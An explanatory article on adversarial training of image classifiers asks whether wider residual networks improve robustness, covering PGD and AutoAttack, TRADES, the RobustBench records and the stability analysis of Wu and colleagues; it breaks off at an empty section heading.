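# Do Wider Networks Help Adversarially Trained Models?

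## Adversarial training, its penalty weight, and what network width means

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep giving the right answer after someone has altered the picture slightly to fool it. The classifiers are neural networks, and practitioners who train them this way usually choose very wide ones, which compute many features side by side in each layer. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a common belief that robust training needs a much wider network than ordinary training does. Researchers disagree about the effects of width. Some think a network cannot become robust without it. Others think widening raises accuracy on ordinary images but makes predictions easier to overturn, unless training penalises changes in prediction more heavily. Still others regard much of the extra size as a poor use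 of computing power.

### Adversarial examples and the 8/255 bound

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, even if the classifier got the original right. The change is often too small for a person to notice. To measure resistance to such inputs, researchers first define which changes count as slight, a choice called the threat model.

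Most of the evidence on width comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give the usual rule for attacks on CIFAR-10 as "no pixel changes by more than 8/255". Colour values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. This is called an ℓ∞ bound because it limits the largest single change, however many values change. Some papers write the bound as ε = 8 and others as 0.031, which is slightly smaller than 8/255. Other tests use an ℓ2 bound, which limits the overall length of the change.

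In the standard test the attacker also has full access to the network's weights, a harsh assumption known as the white-box setting. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detection algorithms spot the altered images almost every time, and that results on such low-resolution images carry over badly to larger ones. From a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so 100% is not a sensible target. Wide and narrow networks can still be compared under the same rule, but both objections limit what the scores mean outside the benchmark.

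### How attackers search: PGD and AutoAttack

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the picture to raise the network's loss. The weights, which training adjusts to lower the loss, stay fixed during the attack. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it grows as that probability falls.

The attack begins by adding a random change δ within the permitted bound to the image x. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters: every value moves by a fixed step α, up or down. If a value has now strayed outside the bound, the attack clips it back to the edge. Then it repeats. In symbols, with S for the set of permitted changes, f for the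 network and y for the correct label, one step is

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{S}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y\big)\right)$$

where "proj" stands for the clipping. With a bound of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, four steps in one direction carry a value from its original level to the edge.

Natural accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly after an attack, so an image misclassified before the attack counts against both scores. Robust accuracy depends on the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the standard tool for both training and testing, reported a natural accuracy of 87.3% for its CIFAR-10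 network. The network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against an attack that takes a single large step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

Even a long PGD run can fail, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures partly to the fixed step size, which lets the loss level off after a few iterations, and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the right class a probability very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, so the attack can't tell how to change the input. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without making the network more robust, because it raises the network's confidence but doesn't change its decisions. Croce and Hein found that PGD was ineffective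 against a published CIFAR-10 model but worked far better once they divided the model's scores by a constant.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss starts with a step twice the size of the bound, halves it whenever progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling cannot flatten, aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
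- FAB searches for the smallest change that tips the image into another class.
- Square Attack ignores gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One defence scored 89.48% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% against the targeted version, which aims at particular classes. Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES, a leading variant of adversarial training, fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), ranks networks by their robust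 accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts attacks tailored to particular defences.

AutoAttack is slow, so many experiments still use PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues report accuracy about one percentage point higher under their own 40-step PGD test than under AutoAttack. Shorter or weaker PGD runs can overestimate robustness by more, so a PGD score in one paper is not directly comparable to an AutoAttack score in another.

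### The training loss and its penalty weight

Mądry and colleagues framed robust training as a nested problem of finding the weights θ that minimize the loss after an attacker has made it as large as the bound allows.

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Standard adversarial training runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images alone. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 in training, and ten steps have since become common. Each step needs its own pass through the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues count a ten-step training iteration as nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

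Wu and colleagues write a more general loss, of which standard adversarial training is one case. For each training image it adds to the natural loss a penalty, λ times the rise in loss that the attack can cause:

$$L(x,y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\hat{x}} \big[\,L(\hat{x},y) - L(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here x̂ ranges over all permitted alterations of x. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes predictions that shift under attack, relative to predictions that are wrong before any attack. It therefore affects what Wu and colleagues call perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class, right or wrong, stays the same under attack.

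At λ = 1 the natural loss cancels, leaving the largest attainable L(x̂, y), which is the loss of standard adversarial training. At λ = 0.5 the total is the average of the natural loss and the attacked loss, an older method that Wu and colleagues credit to Goodfellow. For an image with a natural loss of 0.4 and an attacked loss of 1.0, the total is 0.7 at λ = 0.5 and 1.0 at λ = 1. At λ = 6 it is 4.0, of which 3.6 comes from the penalty, and the quickest way to reduce it is to close the gap between the two losses.

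The version with the widest use beyond λ = 1 changes the penalty itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from an exact split: the robust error of a classifier equals its natural error plus its boundary error, the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. Their TRADES model had a natural accuracy of 84.92%, and AutoAttack left it with 53.08%. Its robust error of 46.92% thus consists of 15.08 points of plain mistakes and 31.84 points of boundary error. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

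$$L\big(f(x),y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{KL}\big(f(x+\delta)\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The correct label y appears only in the natural loss. The penalty compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, and the attack during training searches for an image that increases the divergence between them. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the search has to start from the clean image plus a little random noise.

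The usual value of β is 6, though some later work, including that of Bartoldson and colleagues, uses 5. Zhang and colleagues write this weight as 1/λ, so a larger λ in their paper means a weaker penalty. Wu and colleagues call the weight itself λ, so a larger value means a stronger penalty. The common phrase "TRADES with λ = 6" means 1/λ = 6 in the original paper's notation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty weight by training a single architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a range of weights and attacking each trained model with 20 steps of PGD.

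| TRADES weight | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced natural accuracy by about 4. Between 3 and 5, robust accuracy rose one point for two points of natural accuracy lost. The best setting depends on how much natural accuracy one is willing to give up, and these results don't guarantee that the same setting suits a different network.

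The penalty weights in the two losses are also on different scales. Suppose a network that classifies pictures as cat or dog gives a clean picture probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and gives the attacked picture 0.6 and 0.4. If the animal is a cat, the attack raises the cross-entropy loss by about 0.41, and the divergence is about 0.31. If it is a dog, the same shift lowers the cross-entropy loss by about 1.39, because the prediction has moved towards the correct label, but the divergence is still 0.31. TRADES thus penalises any movement of the prediction, and no value of β turns it into standard adversarial training. A weight of 1 in TRADES gives a different objective from λ = 1 in the general loss, and a weight of 6 in one has no fixed equivalent in the other.

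### Width, depth and parameter counts

Nearly all the networks in this debate are wide residual networks (WRNs), which Zagoruyko and Komodakis designed for ordinary image classification in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). In the name WRN-d-k, d is the depth, or number of layers, and k is the widen factor. A WRN begins with one layer of 16 channels. Each channel is a grid of values that records where a feature appears in the image. Three groups of blocks follow, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels per layer and grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8. Each block has two convolutional layers, which slide 3-by-3 filters across the grid, and adds its result to its input. With N blocks per group, the depth is 6N + 4 (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019), so WRN-28 has four blocks per group, WRN-34 has five and WRN-70 has eleven.

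Widening a network quickly increases its parameters and computation because a convolutional layer needs a separate filter for every pairing of an input channel with an output channel. A layer with 256 channels in and 256 out, as in the last group of a WRN-28-4, has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, about 0.59 million. Tripling k to 12 makes it 768 channels in and 768 out, with about 5.3 million weights, nine times as many. Parameters and the arithmetic for each image therefore grow roughly with the square of k, but only in proportion to the number of blocks. Bartoldson and colleagues list about 6 million parameters for WRN-28-4 and 53 million for WRN-28-12. The ratio is slightly below nine, partly because of rounding and partly because a few pieces, such as the opening layer, do not grow with the square of k.

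| Network | Blocks per group | Channels in the three groups | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 4 | 64, 128, 256 | 6 million |
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 160, 320, 640 | 36 million |
| WRN-28-12 | 4 | 192, 384, 768 | 53 million |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 | 320, 640, 1,280 | 186 million |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 256, 512, 1,024 | 267 million |

The parameter counts for WRN-28-10, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16 come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020). The square rule predicts them fairly well. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-34-20 doubles the width, which multiplies the count by four, and adds a fifth block to each group, which multiplies it by 1.25, so the predicted count is about 180 million. The same rule gives roughly 46 million for WRN-34-10, the network Zhang and colleagues used for their main CIFAR-10 results.

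WRN-70-16 is narrower than WRN-34-20 but has 81 million more parameters because it is deeper. A comparison isolates width only when the depth d stays fixed and the width factor k changes, and many published comparisons change both.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, which can distort a comparison between networks. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on test images tends to keep improving or at least hold steady, so practitioners train for as long as they can. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), which named the pattern, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then falls, even as the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images.

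In their repeat of the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% by the end of training. With TRADES, it fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100, SVHN (pictures of house numbers) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), and smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove it.

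Early stopping, which means saving copies of the network during training and keeping the one with the highest robust accuracy, was the most effective single remedy. With that change alone, standard adversarial training matched the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES, so Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could account for virtually all the recent gains from newer training methods. Gowal and colleagues partly disagreed. When they stopped both methods early on a WRN-28-10 and tested them with a stronger mixture of attacks, TRADES reached 51.91% and standard adversarial training reached 50.80%. That advantage of about one point is real, but it is much smaller than the eight points that a badly chosen stopping time can take off robust accuracy.

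The method for choosing which saved copy of a network to evaluate also affects the reported results. Rice and colleagues took their peak figures from the best result on the test images, which can slightly overstate a network's performance. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024 separate images to choose the copy. They also trained two networks for every setting, because results vary more with adversarial training than with ordinary training, and ran the full test only on the better one.

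## The case for wide networks, and how they became the CIFAR standard

The idea that a robust network must be large comes from the paper that made PGD training standard. In it, Mądry and colleagues concluded that withstanding strong attacks takes "a significantly larger capacity than for correctly classifying benign examples only". Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent, and they raised it by widening the network, which means adding channels to its layers. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already observed on ImageNet in 2016 that capacity matters for adversarial training.

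### Keeping a whole box on the right side

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Ordinary training succeeds if every image falls in the right region. Under an ℓ∞ bound, an attacker can move an image anywhere inside a small box centred on it, so a robust classifier has to keep the whole box in the right region. For a CIFAR image, that box has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value.

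An example with two measurements per picture shows why it can be harder to classify pictures correctly under attack. Suppose two cats are at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a dog is at (2, 0.5). The horizontal line at height 0.25 separates the cats from the dog. Now suppose an attacker can shift either coordinate by up to 0.3, so that each animal becomes a square. The cats' squares reach up to height 0.3, and the dog's reaches down to 0.2. A straight line that passes above both cats' squares is above 0.3 halfway between them, so it cuts through the dog's square or passes above it. A bent line can separate them by passing over the first cat's square, under the dog's and over the second cat's.

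For a straight boundary w·x + b = 0 one can write the condition exactly. The attacker can change the score w·x + b by at most ε times the summed sizes of the weights, so the box around a correctly classified x stays on its side only if

$$|w\cdot x + b| \;>\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the example, w = (0, 1) and b = −0.25, so every animal has a score of size 0.25, which is less than 0.3. For a CIFAR image, the sum runs over all 3,072 values, so shifts too small to see can add up and change the decision.

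Mądry and colleagues illustrated the same contrast with a sketch of points and squares, then described it in terms of the training loss. Once the permitted changes to the input are fixed, the architecture alone determines the lowest loss on attacked inputs that any choice of weights can reach. Longer training therefore can't make up for an architecture whose decision boundary can't bend enough.

The geometry shows that a robust boundary may need more bends than an ordinary one, but not how many more. It doesn't favour width over depth, since both add capacity. It also concerns how well a network can fit its training images, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images.

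### What small and wide networks did in the first experiments

The first test used MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues began with a network that had a convolutional layer with 2 filters, another with 4, and a fully connected layer with 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three sizes, up to sixteen times the original. The attacker could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a far looser bound than for CIFAR-10.

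When trained against PGD, the small networks learned to predict the same digit for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate classifiers. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small network has to give up performance on natural images to gain any robustness. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. At sixteen times the original size, the layers have 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, the same sizes as in the network they used for their main MNIST results. That network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest white-box attack, which ran 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starts.

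"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared only two networks on CIFAR-10, an ordinary residual network and a copy with layers ten times as wide. Each was trained in three ways: on unmodified images, on images from an attack that takes a single large step, and on images from PGD. The last column below gives each network's final loss on the images it was trained on.

| Training images | Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (single step) | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Training loss |
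|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Unmodified | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| Single-step attack | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Single-step attack | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD attack | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD attack | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Widening helped a little even with ordinary training, mostly against the single-step attack. It did not make networks trained on that attack more robust. The narrow and wide versions both classified single-step attacked images more accurately than clean ones, but both had zero accuracy against PGD. A single-step attack produces such a restricted set of altered images that a network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust, so extra capacity does not replace a strong attack during training.

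The main evidence is in the PGD rows. Switching from ordinary training to PGD training lowered natural accuracy by 13.3 points in the simple network but only 7.9 in the wide one, and the capacity view predicts this smaller loss. Under attack, however, the PGD-trained wide network was only 2.1 points more accurate than the simple one, even though ten times the channels means roughly a hundred times the weights. Its lead in natural accuracy was 7.9 points, so the gap between natural and robust accuracy grew from 35.7 points in the simple network to 41.5 in the wide one.

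The training loss helps to explain why the gain under attack was so modest. It was 1.11 for the simple network and 0.0218 for the wide one. The wide network had fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but still got more than half of the attacked test images wrong, a pattern Rice and colleagues later named robust overfitting. If the wide network had already passed its peak accuracy under attack when Mądry and colleagues tested it, their comparison understates the benefit of width, because the simple network had much less room to overfit. One pair of networks isn't enough to tell whether it does.

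Mądry and colleagues also found that greater capacity made transfer attacks less effective. In these attacks, the attacker has no access to the network and crafts the altered image on a different one. As capacity grew, the correlation between the two networks' gradients weakened. This is consistent with the first finding, since a transfer attack works only to the extent that both networks respond to the same changes.

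*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) calls the advice to build bigger networks problematic, arguing that the published models of Mądry and colleagues were not using the capacity they already had. As evidence, it reports that only a few elements of the learned filters differ from zero. It also calls surplus capacity a liability for robustness, citing earlier work in which a very simple classifier that compares an image with the average of each class resisted adversarial examples when properly regularised. Mądry and colleagues had noticed something similar in their MNIST network, whose first layer had learned to threshold pixels while many of its other weights were close to zero. But sparse weights in a trained network do not show that a small network could have found the same solution, and on MNIST the small networks did not find it.

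Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 results "still far from satisfactory" and expected networks of larger capacity to improve them.

### The same argument on ImageNet, with depth

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested the capacity argument on ImageNet. They increased depth, not width, so their experiment supports the claim about capacity but doesn't test the claim about width. Their attack could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255 and used 2,000 PGD steps to push each image into one randomly chosen wrong class. Such an attack is easier to resist than one that accepts any wrong class.

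| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (2,000-step targeted PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Xie and Yuille found that robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy with ordinary training. They concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for the adversarial version. Their explanation is that attacked images form a more complex distribution than clean ones and are harder to fit.

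Quadrupling the depth added 4.5 points, a gain that looks less impressive beside the effects of their other choices. With ResNet-152 held fixed, removing clean images from the training batches raised robust accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2%. They traced this to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over each batch and works badly when clean and attacked images share a batch. Making the normalisation behave in the last ten passes over the training data as it does in testing added another 3.0 points. A researcher who compared a large network with one of these settings and a small network with another could easily have mistaken a gain from the normalisation for a gain from size.

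### From WRN-34-10 to WRN-94-16

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has five residual blocks per group and 160, 320 and 640 channels, the dimensions of a WRN-34-10. Zhang and colleagues also used WRN-34-10 for TRADES, which gave later researchers a good reason to use it when they wanted to compare new methods fairly with these two. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a comparison of published defences, lists WRN-34-10 for both PGD adversarial training and TRADES. The other CIFAR-10 defences it lists use various networks, including a five-layer network, a ResNet-56 and an ensemble of three ResNet-110s.

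The slightly shallower WRN-28-10 became a common choice for training with extra images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues trained one with a large set of unlabelled images and reached 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Three later WRN-28-10 networks trained with extra images, published between 2020 and 2022, reached between 59.64% and 60.04%.

Gowal and colleagues (2020) then varied depth and width in a grid of experiments and trained much larger networks, including WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16. WRN-34-20 is twice as wide as WRN-34-10 and so has roughly four times as many parameters, while WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many as WRN-28-10. With extra data, their WRN-70-16 reached 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost six points above the best of the WRN-28-10 networks just mentioned.

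By 2021 the largest networks held the top places on RobustBench. Croce and colleagues reproduced the three leading CIFAR-10 entries of that year. A WRN-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained with improved data augmentation (random alterations, such as crops, that add variety to a limited set of images) came first at 66.58%. The WRN-70-16 of Gowal and colleagues came second. A WRN-106-16, also from Rebuffi and colleagues, came third at 64.64%, using generated images in place of extra photographs.

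After 2020, the widen factor of the leading networks stopped growing. WRN-70-16, WRN-106-16 and the later WRN-94-16 all have k = 16, and WRN-34-20 is wider than any of them. WRN-94-16 is larger than WRN-70-16 only because it is deeper, with 15 blocks per group instead of 11. By the scaling rule for parameters, WRN-94-16 has about 365 million parameters.

### RobustBench and the CIFAR-10 record

A leaderboard can set a standard only if its scores are comparable, and Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around that requirement. They fix the attacker's budget for each dataset: 8/255 under the ℓ∞ bound for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. They rerun AutoAttack themselves on each submitted network and don't rely on its makers' figures. They also refuse three kinds of defence that tend to defeat standard attacks without making a network much more robust:

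- networks whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, for instance because they round the pixel values first;
- networks that behave randomly, so that the same image can receive different answers;
- networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image.

Each row gives the network's natural accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, architecture and place of publication. It also gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under any attack so far, including attacks that outsiders designed for that one network. One flag marks entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Another marks entries that use extra data, because the maintainers say it "gives a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy".

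The CIFAR-10 record has risen by almost 30 points since 2017. Two groups set records in 2023. Wang and colleagues trained on images from improved diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step, and Peng and colleagues modified the WRN architecture.

| Network | Architecture | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WRN-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
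| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES), 2019 | WRN-34-10 | None | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WRN-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | Extra photographs | 65.88% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | Extra photographs | 66.58% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WRN-70-16 | Generated images | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Modified WRN | Generated images | 71.07% |
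| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated images | 73.71% |

The 2024 record still stood in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the WRN-94-16 has a natural accuracy of 93.68%. In second place is the same WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, an operation added after training to suppress small variations in the network's internal features. Under plain AutoAttack, the modified network has higher robust accuracy than the original, 75.28% against 73.71%. A tailored attack that approximates the gradient through MeanSparse lowers this to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks it by that figure. Another network by Bartoldson and colleagues is third, with just over 71%.

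The RobustBench leaderboard of April 2026 shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with much lower accuracy. A WRN-70-16 by Wang and colleagues, trained with 50 million generated images, leads with 42.67% under AutoAttack and 75.22% natural accuracy. A MeanSparse version of that network comes second, with 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the tailored attack.

The top entries on both leaderboards are still wide residual networks, and all of them date from 2023 or 2024. More recent work often adds parts to such networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes replacing the usual final layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of features, with one that measures distance to typical examples of each class. Wang adds the new layer to existing adversarially trained networks, trains only that layer for a short time, and reports higher robust accuracy for several of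 them.

### Why the ranking cannot isolate width

In the table of records, wider networks tend to be more robust. But the first and last entries differ in almost everything a researcher can choose, so this correlation doesn't show that width made the models more robust.

| Choice | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 34 | 94 |
| Widen factor | 10 | 16 |
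| Parameters | About 46 million | About 365 million |
| Additional training images | None | 300 million |
| Loss | Standard adversarial training | TRADES with β = 5 |
| PGD steps in training | 7 | 10 |
| Activation function | ReLU | SiLU |
| Weight averaging | None reported | Decay rate 0.995 |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 44.04% | 73.71% |

The activation function is the operation each unit applies to its input. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a corner at zero, which SiLU replaces with a smooth curve. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network during training. After each update, the copy's weights become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the new weights, which is roughly an average over the last 200 updates. The researchers then test the copy. Neither technique involves width, and the leaderboard has no column for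 either.

The images probably matter most. WRN-34-10 scored 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues and 53.08% for Zhang and colleagues, who used TRADES. In 2022, a WRN-34-10 trained with 10 million generated images scored 60.27%, 16 points above the Mądry result with the same depth and width. WRN-70-16 likewise rose from 65.88% in 2020 to 70.69% in 2023. A PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network, reached 58.50% after training with 100 million generated images, more than five points above the TRADES WRN-34-10.

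These comparisons show that choices other than width can strongly affect robustness. They don't show that width is useless, because the leaderboard contains no narrow network with all the other advantages of the 2024 record-holder. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the record-holder, also fit scaling laws that relate robustness to size, data and computation, but the ranking doesn't include that information.

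The extra-data flag makes the problem worse for a casual reader because it marks additional photographs but not generated images. The record-holder therefore counts as a network without extra data, although it trained with 6,000 generated images for every original one, a number given in a note under the title. The quality of generated images also varies. Bartoldson and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match more closely. Their generators' scores ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65, so two entries that each list 50 million generated images may have trained on images of very different quality.

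Network size and the amount of training data also tend to grow together, because both require more computation. The 2024 record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. A group with enough computing power to train a WRN-94-16 can usually train it on hundreds of millions of images too, while a group with a single graphics card can do neither. Each entry is also the best result that its makers chose to submit, and they have little reason to submit the same recipe at widen factors of 4, 8 and 16. A trend line fitted through the leaderboard would therefore attribute to width some of the gains that came from other uses of a larger computing budget, such as more data.

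The convention is also self-reinforcing. Bartoldson and colleagues knew that Peng and colleagues had gained 0.38 points by altering the architecture, but they chose the ordinary wide residual network because researchers on this problem widely use it. That choice is sensible because it keeps results comparable, but it also made the next record likely to be a wide residual network whether or not that is the best architecture. The fact that so many top results use wide residual networks is therefore weaker evidence for width than it seems.

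RobustBench also includes no networks with ordinary training, as *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much natural accuracy robust networks give up, points out. Without them, one cannot tell how much of a wide network's natural accuracy comes from its size and how much from a better robust training method. *VanillaBench* found that recent robust networks come closer to the natural accuracy of ordinarily trained networks than early ones did, but the gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. The experiments of Mądry and colleagues were small, but they included ordinary training at both widths and changed only the width between the two networks. No pair of record-holders in the table differs only in width.

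## The case that widening costs stability unless the penalty grows

Wu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which the leaderboard lacks. They trained 34-layer wide residual networks on the same CIFAR-10 images, with the same loss and schedule, and varied only the widen factor and the penalty weight λ. In the version published at NeurIPS 2021, they argue that at a fixed λ a wider network classifies ordinary images better but changes its predictions more easily under attack. They recommend training wider networks with a larger λ rather than avoiding them.

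### A lower natural loss and a higher penalty

Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34-1 and WRN-34-10 with TRADES at λ = 6, the value Zhang and colleagues had suggested, and tracked both parts of the training loss, the natural loss and the penalty, over 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. The wider network, WRN-34-10, reached a lower natural loss but a higher penalty. If width only added capacity, it should have lowered both.

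This can happen because training minimises only the total of the natural loss and λ times the divergence. Suppose one set of weights gives a natural loss of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.10, and another gives 0.5 and 0.15. At λ = 6 the totals are 1.5 and 1.4, so the second set is better, although its predictions move further under attack. At λ = 12 the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the first set is better. A narrow network may have no weights that bring the natural loss down to 0.5, so the second solution may be available only to a wider network.

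Wu and colleagues plotted the same two terms for other values of λ, for CIFAR-100, and for a second type of network. The gap between wide and narrow networks already existed during training, so they don't regard it as a form of robust overfitting.

### Robust images are both correct and stable

To connect the two terms with accuracy, Wu and colleagues divide the test images by two yes-or-no questions. An image x with label y is correctly classified if the network's prediction f(x) equals y. It is stable if no permitted alteration changes the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. It is robust if the network predicts y for every permitted alteration. The three sets are related exactly:

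$$\{x : f(\hat{x}) = y \text{ for all } \hat{x}\} \;=\; \{x : f(x) = y\} \,\cap\, \{x : f(\hat{x}) = f(x) \text{ for all } \hat{x}\}$$

If the network predicts y for every permitted alteration of an image, it also predicts y for the original, because leaving the image alone is one of the permitted alterations. The image is therefore correct, and it is also stable because every altered version gets the same prediction as the original. Conversely, if the original gets y and no alteration changes the prediction, every altered version gets y.

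Natural accuracy measures the size of the first set on the right-hand side. Wu and colleagues knew of no existing measure for the second, so they introduced one and called it perturbation stability. They estimate it with an attack, which can miss perturbations that would change the model's prediction, so the measured figure, like robust accuracy, is an upper estimate.

Their averages for WRN-34-10 at λ = 6 are a natural accuracy of 84.90%, a stability of 67.25% and a robust accuracy of 54.18%. Subtraction then sorts the test images into four groups:

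| Prediction on the original | Unchanged by the attack | Changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54.18% | 30.72% |
| Wrong | 13.07% | 2.03% |

Zhang and colleagues call the 30.72% in the top row the boundary error. The 13.07% below the robust images counts towards stability even though the network misclassifies those images, so stability is hard to interpret by itself.

The same arithmetic gives a formula for robust accuracy, in percentage points:

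$$\text{robust} \;=\; \text{natural} + \text{stability} - 100 + (\text{wrong and unstable})$$

Wu and colleagues tested TRADES networks at three widths, and the last term stayed close to 2 points at each width. Robust accuracy therefore changes by almost the same amount as the sum of natural accuracy and stability. If widening adds one point of natural accuracy and removes two points of stability, robust accuracy drops by about one point.

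### Natural accuracy against stability

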